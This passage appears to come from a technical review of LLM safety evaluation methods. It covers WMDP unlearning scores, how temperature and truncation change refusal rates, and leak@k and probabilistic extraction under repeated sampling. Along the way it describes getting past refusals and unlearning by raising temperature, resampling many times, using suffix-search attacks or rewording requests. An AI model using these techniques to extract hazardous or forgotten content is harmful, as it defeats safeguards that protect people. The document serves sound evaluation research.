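| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Zephyr's biosecurity score of 65.5% corresponds to knowing 54% of the answers, and a score of 29.3% corresponds to knowing about 6%. But for Gemma-7b-Inst on MMLU, the same calculation gives 7% from its first-token score of 30.2% and 34% from its written answers. A first-token score close to chance can therefore mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that the score fails to measure it.

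The MMLU column makes a general formatting failure unlikely, since the same method still finds most of Zephyr's ordinary knowledge after unlearning. A failure limited to hazardous subjects is harder to rule out. CUT might have taught the model to start its answers to questions about dangerous biology with something other than a letter, and the ranking of the four letters would then be weak evidence of what it would write. Comparing the option mass on WMDP questions before and after unlearning would help detect this.

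A model's output logits may not reveal everything it knows, so Li and colleagues looked for the missing knowledge inside the network. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct option from the model's internal activity. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge was removed than the option scores are, because it doesn't depend on how the reply begins, though a linear probe could miss knowledge stored in a more complex form.

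They also tried an automated attack that searches for text to add to a prompt to make the model answer. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. This test did examine generated text, but for only one biosecurity question and one cybersecurity question.

A low WMDP score is therefore reasonable evidence that unlearning has damaged a model's knowledge of the tested subjects, particularly when probe results agree. But neither a low score nor a high one measures how often the model would write harmful instructions. Users can word open questions in many ways, and repeated sampling may produce an answer that a single greedy reply doesn't. A model with strong refusal training could also rank the right letter first on every question and still refuse to discuss any of them, much as the smallest Llama 2 model did with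 moral scenarios.

Researchers still use WMDP accuracy to support claims about generated text. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents the benchmark as a test of how well unlearning suppresses hazardous generated content, but measures forgetting by accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. To test the claim directly, an evaluator would have to ask open questions on the same subjects, generate replies with a stated sampler, and have experts judge whether the replies contain usable hazardous information.

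## How sampler settings change measured safety

Several teams have measured how the sampler affects safety results by varying it while keeping the model, prompts and judge fixed. Measured safety usually falls as temperature rises. In the most detailed of these experiments, though, measured safety barely changes until the temperature passes 1.0, and by 1.6 the text no longer makes sense.

### Early results on temperature, top-p and top-k

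In *S-Eval*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested chat models from the Qwen and Llama 2 families on harmful requests in English. They set temperature to 0, 0.5 or 1, top-p to 0, 0.5 or 1, and top-k to 0, 50 or 100 (where 0 presumably stands for greedy decoding), changing one setting at a time. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they had trained for the task, labeled responses as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 88% against human labels. Safety fell as temperature or top-p rose, but raising top-k lowered it only at first. Their explanation is that once the sampler keeps all the tokens that decide between a safe and an unsafe response, any further tokens are too improbable to matter.

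The design guarantees some of this fall, because Yuan and colleagues used only prompts that the models had answered safely under greedy decoding. The score started at 100% and could only go down. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts safely under greedy decoding, and at temperature 1 ten of those responses become unsafe while ten of the other 20 become safe. The model is as safe as before, but a test using only the 80 prompts it answered safely under greedy decoding shows a fall from 100% to 87.5%. S-Eval is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

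Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, studied reasoning models. They sampled K = 5 responses to each prompt and judged each one with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that had matched human labels on 88% of 272 responses. With sᵢ equal to 1 if response i is safe and 0 if it is not, two of their measures for a prompt are

Safe@1 = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Safe@K = 1 if all K responses are safe, and 0 otherwise

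and both are then averaged over the prompts. For R1-7B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further for reasoning, Safe@K fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k made little difference.

Safe@K can fall without any increase in harmful responses. Suppose a model always answers one prompt safely and never answers another safely. Safe@1 and Safe@5 are both 50%. If a higher temperature makes each response to either prompt safe half the time, Safe@1 is still 50%, but Safe@5 drops to about 3% because it requires all five responses to be safe. Temperature makes responses vary more, which alone should lower Safe@K somewhat. Jiang and colleagues also plotted Safe@1 and concluded that safety got worse in general, so variation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The samples were also small. If the experiment used one of SafeChain's small prompt sets,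 which have 60 and 50 prompts, a drop of ten points is five or six prompts.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two models, one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and the other on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Both were trained to decide whether a request is safe before reasoning about it. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded much more often once the temperature exceeded 0.8. Higher top-p and top-k also raised the success rate, but by less.

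The three experiments gave somewhat different results for top-p, perhaps partly because they covered different ranges. S-Eval covered the whole range from 0 to 1, while a change from 0.90 to 0.95 affects only tokens near the cut-off.

### How the first few tokens can change a whole response

Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a sampler can change the rest of a response by changing only its opening. In the earlier example, the model gives a harmful answer if it opens with "Sure" or "Here", or with "I" followed by "'d". Without truncation, the effect of temperature on the first two tokens alone raises the share of harmful responses from about 20% at temperature 0.6 to 31% at 1.0 and 39% at 1.5.

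Howard and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-7B, which refuses in very uniform language. Under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark began "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2.0, 43% of samples diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. A 13% chance of diverging at each token is enough to produce that rate, since 0.87⁴ is about 0.57.

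About half of the responses that didn't begin with the standard refusal opening, or roughly 21% of all samples, didn't match any other known refusal opening either. Yet the model still refused in 93% of its samples for the JailbreakBench prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. Most of the responses without the standard opening must therefore have refused in other words, so a different first token makes compliance possible but often doesn't lead to it.

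Across seven models and three sets of prompts, between 84% and 98% of greedy refusals remained coherent refusals at temperature 2.0, which is far above the usual recommendations. As with S-Eval, the drop in refusals overstates the net effect because the comparison follows only prompts that started as refusals. When the greedy response was neither a refusal nor harmful, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the samples were harmful.

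### Why unsafe responses can become rarer again

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested one model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct-SFT, over a wider range of temperatures. Their paper is mainly about reasoning models, but this one is an ordinary chat model. They set top-p to 0.9 and collected one response to each of 436 harmful requests from the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from another, AILuminate.

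Three models judged the responses. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled each response in both sets safe or unsafe. SORRY-Bench's own judge, a trained Mistral model, decided whether each response fulfilled the request, and Llama Guard 2 judged the AILuminate responses. The table gives the percentage of responses that each judge labelled unsafe or fulfilled.

| Temperature | SORRY-Bench, Haiku | SORRY-Bench, fulfilled | AILuminate, Haiku | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 |
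|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 14.1 | 4.2 |
| 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 7.5 |

Haiku's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench barely changed at temperatures up to 1.0. Two greedy runs with identical settings gave 3.9% and 3.0%, a gap as large as that between any two temperatures in that range. The type of truncation also made little difference at temperature 1.0, where the rate was 4.1% with a top-k of 50 and 3.0% with a min-p of 0.1.

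The number of unsafe responses on SORRY-Bench rose from 15 to 36 at 1.3, then fell to 25 at 1.6. That fall could easily be chance, but it is more convincing because unsafe responses on AILuminate also fell, from about 169 at 1.3 to 134 at 1.6.

There is a simple reason why the curve can turn down. To be harmful, a response must comply with the request and also make enough sense to be of use:

P(harmful) = P(no refusal) × P(usable, given no refusal)

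Temperature tends to raise the first factor and lower the second. The second can fall quickly because a long answer has many chances to go wrong. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of turning the text into nonsense. A 300-token set of instructions then stays coherent 74% of the time. If the chance rises to 1%, the instructions stay coherent only 5% of the time, while a 20-token refusal still stays coherent 82% of the time. High temperatures can therefore ruin long harmful answers well before they ruin short refusals.

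The temperature at which output breaks down depends on truncation. Howard and colleagues chose truncation methods suited to high temperatures, and most prompts refused under greedy decoding still got coherent refusals at temperature 2.0. With a top-p of 0.9, OLMo 3's output had broken down by 1.6. A claim that a model is "safe above temperature 1.5" would therefore apply only to the sampler tested, and a user could undo that safety by adding min-p.

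Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that compliance with harmful requests was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature tested, 1.0. He ran four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, five times each at temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Top-p and top-k were off, so the runs at 1.0 sampled from the raw distribution. But the share of prompts whose label changed between the five runs rose from 5–12% at temperature 0, depending on the model, to 13–24% at temperature 1.0.

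Larsen suggests the text may have become less coherent. This is possible for small models sampled without truncation, but none of his three labels covers incoherent text, so they can't show whether it happened. OLMo 3 showed no such drop at temperature 1.0, though it used top-p 0.9.

### Broken text that counts as safe

In the OLMo table, fulfilment is zero at a temperature of 1.6. Latif and colleagues attribute this to degenerate output, so the zero is not evidence that the model is safe. The most dangerous temperature depends on the judge, and is 1.0 by fulfilment, 1.3 by Haiku's labels and 1.6 by Llama Guard 2.

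The judges disagree partly because they measure different things. Gibberish doesn't fulfil a request, so a fulfilment judge scores it the same as a refusal. A classifier that detects dangerous subject matter may still flag a jumble of words about weapons. Many rubrics also have no separate category for gibberish. In another experiment, Latif and colleagues told the judge that a response is safe if it refuses, deflects or has no substantive harmful content, and a page of random words meets that definition.

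How an evaluator counts nonsense responses can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose a model at a high temperature produces 1,000 responses, of which 600 are nonsense, 340 are refusals and 60 are harmful. An evaluator can correctly report that 94% of responses were not harmful, that 34% were refusals, or that 15% of the readable responses were harmful. If the same model at a normal temperature gives 950 refusals and 50 harmful responses, raising the temperature increases the harmful share from 5% to 6% of all responses, but from 5% to 15% of readable ones.

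Howard and colleagues score coherence separately with a small language model, DistilGPT-2, so that degenerate text doesn't count as a preserved refusal. This keeps nonsense from improving the score, but some of the refusals counted as lost then turned into nonsense rather than compliance. Reporting refusals, harmful answers and broken text as three separate shares would be clearer.

Unusable responses can also be mistaken for safe ones at ordinary temperatures. ChatGLM3-6B, an older Chinese model, got its highest S-Eval safety score in Korean, but Yuan and colleagues found that many of its Korean responses were irrelevant or repetitive. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, often failed to reach a final answer. Latif and colleagues ran it on AILuminate's 1,200 prompts and got 765 answers, of which 140 (18.3%) were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe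 rate to 11.7%.

Even on readable text, the choice of judge can affect the results more than a moderate change in temperature. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 responses from two of his models. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3% as compliance and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6%. That gap is wider than any difference Haiku 4.5 recorded for OLMo 3 between temperatures 0 and 1.0. An evaluator who changes the sampler and the judge at the same time can't tell which one changed the result.

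### Which sampler should a safety test use?

The developer's published default is the obvious setting to test because it comes closest to ordinary use. If most people never change the settings, the rate of a behaviour at the default is the best available estimate of how often they will see it. Jiang and colleagues used this approach in part of SafeChain. For example, they ran the smaller R1 models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, at temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20.

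Testing each model at its developer's default settings makes the models harder to compare, and a developer can improve a safety score by recommending a lower temperature. Inference engines don't always apply the defaults. Such a test also doesn't show what happens when someone changes them, which takes one line of code.

By 2023, researchers had shown that changing the generation settings alone can weaken refusals in open models, as Howard and colleagues note. The argument for testing a range of settings is that a developer who publishes weights can't later take a setting away from users, and so should know how the model behaves under any setting they are likely to try.

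The range of sampler settings an evaluator could test has no natural end, and reporting only the worst result exaggerates the risk. If a model's true unsafe rate were 3.5% at each of eight settings, and an evaluator ran 436 independent prompts at each, the highest of the eight measured rates would average nearly 5% by chance alone. The evaluator would have to rerun the worst setting with fresh samples to get a fair estimate.

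Testing a range of samplers also covers only a small part of what a determined user can do. When Latif and colleagues reworded SORRY-Bench requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 91.5% of them under the most effective style, up from 13.1%. No sampler setting in their OLMo experiment had nearly as large an effect, although the two results come from different models.

Others prefer to test the raw distribution, as in Larsen's runs at temperature 1.0. This distribution doesn't depend on anyone's recommendation or an engine's defaults, so a difference between two models tested on the same prompts comes from the models. It also includes response openings that truncation would remove, and evaluators can use it to calculate other samplers' next-token probabilities.

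Safety measured on the raw distribution may describe a setup that hardly anyone uses. The raw distribution matches the recommended settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but for a model that ships with strong truncation, it includes text that users with the default settings never see, some of it nonsense. It is also not a worst case, because other settings can make harmful output more likely. If a harmful opening has a raw probability of 0.6 and a refusal has 0.4, a temperature of 0.6 raises the harmful share to 66%, and greedy decoding produces the harmful opening every time.

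For a model with published weights, the default settings seem the best choice for the main figure, since at least some users run the model that way. The OLMo results suggest that extra runs at temperatures between 0 and 1.0 would add little for a similar model. A run at about 1.3 would add more, provided that the evaluator also reports how much of the text was still readable.

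## What greedy decoding misses and repeated sampling finds

Many safety evaluations use greedy decoding because it needs only one response per prompt, which takes far less compute than sampling a hundred. It also looks reproducible, since the sampler makes no random choices. But the evaluator then sees only one of the many responses the model could give.

In the running example, "I" and then "can't" are the most probable tokens, so greedy decoding produces a refusal and the evaluator records no harm. Sampling from the raw distribution gives a harmful answer 31% of the time. Greedy decoding would produce the same refusal if that share were 3% or one in a billion. It can also overstate a risk when a harmful opening is only slightly more probable than a refusal.

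### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose a behaviour has rate q for one prompt under one sampler. A single response lacks it with probability 1 − q, and k independent responses all lack it with probability (1 − q)^k. Therefore

P(at least one in k) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

| Rate q | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
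| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A behaviour with a rate of 1% will probably appear in 100 samples, while greedy decoding may never show it.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so an average rate over many prompts is not enough to use it. For example, if 100 prompts each have a rate of 1%, drawing 100 samples per prompt will reveal the behaviour on about 63 of them. If one prompt always triggers the behaviour and the other 99 never do, the average rate is still 1%, but the evaluator will find the behaviour on only one prompt, however many samples they draw.

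Judging errors also accumulate over repeated samples. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, about 63% of prompts that produce only harmless responses will have at least one response flagged in 100 samples. An evaluator who reports the worst of many samples therefore has to check flagged responses much more carefully than one who reports an average.

### What a clean run rules out

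An evaluator who finds no harmful response in n samples can calculate how high the true rate might still be. With a true rate of q, a clean run has probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. A clean run of 100 responses gives an upper bound of about 3%, and a clean run of 1,000 gives 0.3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean responses. A single clean sample gives an upper bound of 95%, and a single greedy response gives no bound because it isn't a random draw.

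The bound holds only for the prompt and sampler tested, so it doesn't cover response openings that truncation removed. An evaluator can calculate the probability of one exact text, such as a memorised password, from the logits instead of sampling.

### Unlearned models under repeated sampling

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, based an evaluation method on such bounds. The evaluator samples n responses to a prompt, scores each for leaked information, and calculates an upper bound on the leakage rate. When the score is binary (leak or no leak), they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula for proportions. It gives the result above for zero leaks, and about 7.6% for three leaks in 100 responses.

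For scores that measure partial leakage on a scale from 0 to 1, the method takes the share of responses above a chosen threshold and adds a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n), where α is the accepted chance of error. This works for any scoring rule but is much less precise for rare events. With α at 0.05, if none of 1,024 responses exceeds the threshold, the upper bound is 3.8% instead of 0.3%.

Scholten and colleagues applied the method to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but the upper bound on leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. This bound is not an estimate of leakage, and it depends heavily on the number of samples. With 28 responses, it is above 10% even if none leak, while with 1,024 responses it is above 10% only if roughly 85 or more leak.

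They also tested three small models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. For the individual requests they show, the average toxicity of 1,024 responses was clearly higher than the toxicity of the greedy response. Comparing a greedy result with an average is fairer than comparing it with an upper bound, which exceeds the observed rate by design.

The proposed remedy makes the model's output less random on the material it should forget. Further training concentrates probability on fewer tokens when the model answers questions about that material, and the sampler switches to temperature 0 whenever the model's average confidence passes a threshold. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the temperature rule, but the effect of the training remains.

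### Leak@k and the most revealing of many responses

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, object that an average over single responses doesn't describe a user who keeps trying. They score each response S from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete leak) and measure the expected score of the most revealing response among k:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)]

If every score is either 0 or 1, this equals 1 − (1 − q)^k for each question.

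To estimate it, the evaluator draws n responses, with n at least as large as k, and counts the leaks, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain no leak. With four responses, one leak and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the leak, so the estimate is 0.5. For partial scores, the evaluator sorts the responses from lowest score s₁ to highest score sₙ, sets s₀ to 0, and adds up

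(s_j − s_(j−1)) × [1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)]

for j from 1 to n. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Taking the highest score from a single batch of k is also unbiased, but it varies more because it ignores the other responses.

Even the better estimator is noisy for a single question when k is close to n. With 200 responses and k = 128, the estimate is 0 if no response leaks and 0.64 if one does. These errors largely average out over a whole benchmark. In 25 repeated evaluations on 400 questions, the standard deviation at k = 128 was 0.0066.

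The main experiments drew 200 responses per question from models trained to forget part of what they knew:

| Benchmark | Model | Material to forget | Measure of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama 3.2 1B | Facts about 20 of 200 fictional authors | Whether the response conveys the correct answer |
| MUSE-News | Llama 2 7B | BBC news articles | Overlap with keywords in the answer |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Zephyr-7B | Hazardous knowledge | Chosen option, or a model's rating of free text |

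Generating all 80,000 responses for TOFU took 10 minutes on Nvidia A40 GPUs, and scoring them took another 30. Computing time is therefore a poor reason to rely on greedy decoding for a model this small.

The next table gives leak@k on TOFU at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, the raw distribution. "Original" is the model before unlearning, and "Retrained" is a model trained without the material to be forgotten. The other rows are unlearning methods, including RULE-GradDiff, which uses the researchers' own procedure.

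| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

The retrained model was never trained on the facts about the 20 authors, yet it scores 0.622 at k = 128, presumably because 128 sampled answers about an author's genre or birthplace often include the right one by chance. GradDiff and NPO score well above 0.622, which is evidence that knowledge remains after unlearning with these methods. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below it, so their leakage could also come from chance. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget, which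 is harder to accept as stated given the retrained model's score.

The opening example in *Leak@k* has the same problem. The question is which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. With greedy decoding, the unlearned models wrote irrelevant text, but each produced 669 in the worst of 64 samples, as did the retrained model.

A user also has to recognise the leak. They can often spot dangerous instructions among 128 responses, but if they ask for an unknown author's name and get dozens of different names, they may have no way to pick the right one. Leak@k therefore overstates what a user learns when they can't check the answers.

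The NPO figures also show how unevenly leaks are spread over the questions. If every question had the average rate of 0.206, eight samples would reveal a leak on 84% of them. The measured figure is 47.6%, because some questions leak often and others hardly ever. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit the growth with the curve

leak@k = 1 − (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ)

where a larger γ means faster growth. For NPO, γ is 0.223, so each doubling of k reduces the part not yet leaked by about 14%.

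### Similar averages, different questions

Greedy decoding measured NPO's average leakage on TOFU fairly accurately, at 19.0% compared with 20.5% for single samples. But the two methods often disagreed about which questions leaked, and their averages were close because the disagreements in each direction nearly cancelled out. Sampled responses leaked 10.7% of the time on the 81% of questions with a safe greedy answer, and 62.4% of the time on the 19% with a leaking one.

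For most of the other models, greedy decoding slightly overstated the average leak rate across samples. The original model leaked on 34.3% of questions under greedy decoding and in 30.8% of samples. Whether greedy decoding understates risk therefore depends largely on k, the number of attempts. It clearly does when a user tries 100 times, but it may not when a user asks once.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that unlearning methods mostly ranked the same as under greedy decoding, whatever the sampler settings and k. One exception is that LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO up to k = 64 but more at k = 128. Greedy decoding is therefore probably enough for at least a first comparison of methods, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a model no longer reveals something.

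### Which sampler settings bring leaks out

On TOFU, leakage barely rose with k when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1.0, but it rose clearly when top-p was 1.0, even at temperature 0.2. Temperature and top-p both mattered on MUSE-News, though top-p again had the larger effect. Reisizadeh and colleagues call top-p the main driver of leakage.

The range they tested probably explains much of this. A top-p of 0.2 removes every alternative whenever the leading token has at least 20% of the probability, so it is close to greedy decoding. The lowest top-p among the published settings listed earlier is 0.80. A temperature of 0.2 is less restrictive because it keeps every token. It raises the odds between two tokens to the fifth power, so a token half as probable as the leader is still sampled about 3% of the time and will almost certainly appear at least once in 128 tries.

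Sampling one unlikely token can be enough to make the rest of an answer likely. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked an unlearned model the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After "£", the model gave "4" a probability of 0.18. Once the sampler had picked "4", the model gave the next digit a probability of 0.64 and a later digit 0.86.

These averages come from only two leaking responses in 500, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is. If the leak rate were two in 500, a user who tried 128 times would have a 40% chance of seeing the price at least once.

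RULE, the researchers' own procedure, samples the unlearned model repeatedly, adds the leaking responses to the material to be forgotten, and trains again. On TOFU, this lowered leak@128 to 0.041, far below the retrained model's 0.622. A model that simply didn't know the answers would guess them more often, so RULE seems to have taught the model to avoid correct answers, which is different from not knowing them but may be what a developer wants. On MUSE-News the improvement was much smaller, from 0.94 for NPO to 0.68 with RULE.

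WMDP, normally scored by comparing the logits of the option letters, is a poor fit for leak@k. Random guessing among four options produces the right answer at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. Accuracy rose with k for RMU, an unlearning method from the WMDP team, but this is therefore weak evidence that the model retained the knowledge. NPO's accuracy stayed at 26% for every k, and when the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it 94% of the time.

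Free-text answers are better evidence. When a judge model scored them, the model unlearned with RMU leaked hardly anything at temperature 0.2 and top-p 0.2, but with both set to 1.0 it leaked clearly more as the number of samples, k, grew. The NPO model scored zero because it wrote gibberish, which Reisizadeh and colleagues describe as excessive forgetting.

### How much risk does greedy evaluation hide?

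Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, apply the same reasoning to harmful requests. They compare the share of attack prompts with a harmful greedy response, R_greedy, with the share that yield at least one harmful response in k samples, R(k). Their "deterministic illusion index" is the part of the k-sample risk that greedy decoding doesn't show:

I(k) = [R(k) − R_greedy] / R(k)

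An index near 0 means the two tests find about the same risk, and an index near 1 means greedy decoding finds almost none of the risk that repeated sampling does. The table lists four of the seven models.

| Model | R_greedy | R(8) | Difference | I(8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 0.81 |
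| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 0.89 |

In Joshi and colleagues' figures, the stronger models are safer under both greedy decoding and eight-sample testing. The paper nevertheless concludes that greedy decoding misses more of the risk in more capable models. Its index rises because the greedy rate falls, but the difference between the two tests is almost the same for the last three models. It is also doubtful that the figures are measurements. The paper describes an experiment with real models and standard prompts, but the caption of its results table refers to "our simulations".

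The theoretical argument doesn't depend on the table. If the greedy response to a prompt is safe and the harmful rate q is at least ε, then a greedy test understates the k-sample risk by at least 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 1% and k at 16, that is about 15 percentage points. This follows directly from the definitions and applies to any q, however small. If q is one in a million, the risk over 16 samples is only about 0.0016%, so the greedy test misses very little.

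The argument is therefore convincing only where someone has measured q. It is somewhat convincing on TOFU, where 10.7% of NPO's samples leaked on questions with safe greedy answers. For harmful requests whose greedy response was neither a refusal nor harmful, Howard and colleagues found that about 1% of responses sampled at a temperature of 2.0 were harmful. At that average rate, at most 15% of such prompts would yield a harmful response in 16 tries, and fewer if a few prompts produced most of the harmful responses.

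Joshi and colleagues also mistakenly treat greedy decoding as the case k = 1. One random sample is harmful with probability q, but greedy decoding always gives the same response to a given prompt, and that response is either harmful or safe. The difference matters most when the model's most likely response is harmful, because greedy decoding then shows more risk than a single random sample would.

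A high index doesn't always mean that a model has retained secrets that greedy decoding misses. In the TOFU results at k = 128, the index is 0.74 for NPO and 0.87 for the retrained model, which never learned the secrets. Reporting R(k) and R_greedy separately, along with k and the sampler settings, is more informative.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't always give the same answer

Repeated runs by Latif and colleagues and by Larsen showed that greedy decoding is also less reproducible than it looks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how outputs can differ between runs even when the sampler makes no random choices.

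Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU nevertheless gave exactly the same result every time, so Thinking Machines Lab found the common explanation for varying answers inadequate. That explanation is that a GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time.

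The same prompt can get slightly different logits depending on how many other people are using the server. The main cause is the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums on its own. With a small one, the software may split a sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of the additions.

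Such small differences change a greedy response only when two tokens are almost tied. If "can't" has a probability of 0.5001 and "'d" has 0.4999, rounding could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, because all later tokens depend on that choice. Suiche reports in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* that the responses in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment matched for 102 tokens before diverging. According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, standard vLLM produced 80 different completions at temperature 0, and the modified version produced one.

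The modification makes the calculations batch-invariant, meaning that each sum adds its terms in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab had to do this for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which all add up many numbers. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, notes that the published code demonstrates the method by running Qwen3-8B deterministically in vLLM. The method is somewhat slower, because a fixed order can leave cores idle when the batch is small. Joshi and colleagues write that later deterministic versions of vLLM and SGLang reduce the slowdown, but it is still noticeable.

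Repeating a greedy test on an ordinary server can't replace sampling. Rounding may reverse a near tie, but it won't make "'d" at a probability of 0.3 overtake "can't" at 0.7, so a thousand greedy runs could all miss a harmful answer that a random sampler produces often. Batch-invariant software can make sampled responses repeatable too, if the evaluator records the random seed, the number that determines the sampler's choices. The evaluator can then publish 100 sampled responses per prompt that another team can reproduce exactly.

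## Calculating deployment probabilities from logits

An evaluator who has the raw logits and knows every sampler setting can calculate the exact probability that a model would give a particular response, without sampling. The evaluator uses forced scoring, but applies the sampler's penalties, temperature and truncation to the full list of logits at each position, in the order the engine uses, before reading the token's probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response under those settings.

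For example, suppose the tokens in a three-token response that opens with "Sure" have raw probabilities of 0.03, 0.80 and 0.90. The first token comes from the four-token distribution used earlier, and each of the other two positions has only one other possible token.

| Sampler | First token | Second token | Third token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distribution | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.16% |
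| Temperature 0.6 | 0.0034 | 0.910 | 0.975 | 0.30% |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0.910 | 1 | 0% |

Temperature 0.6 makes "Sure" much less probable and the next two tokens slightly more probable, so the whole response becomes about seven times rarer. A user who tried 100 times would have an 89% chance of seeing it from the raw distribution, a 26% chance at temperature 0.6, and no chance if top-p were also applied.

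### Memorised training text

Researchers who study memorisation do this calculation routinely, because they already know which text they are looking for. In their usual test, called discoverable extraction, they split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often 50 tokens each. They then give the model the prefix and check whether greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly.

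Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this yes-or-no result with the probability p_z that the sampler produces the exact suffix. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts produce the suffix at least once with probability p or more. Solving the earlier formula for repeated sampling for the number of attempts gives

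n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

For a 90% chance of seeing the three-token response above, a user would need 106 attempts with the raw distribution and about 760 at temperature 0.6.

The greedy test is the special case of this definition in which n and p are both 1 and the sampler uses a top-k of 1 or a temperature approaching 0. Every token then has a probability of either 1 or 0, so the suffix has probability 1 if each of its tokens ranks first at its position, and 0 otherwise.

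A single token can make greedy decoding miss a suffix that sampling can produce. In one passage, the correct token ranked first at every position of the suffix except the 37th, where it ranked second, for Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token at that position, and its output never returned to the correct text. With temperature 1 and top-k 40, the sampler settings used in the main experiments, the model produces the exact suffix 16.2% of the time.

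Hayes and colleagues also checked the calculation against sampling. They drew 1,000 continuations from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the measured chance of extraction matched the calculated one.

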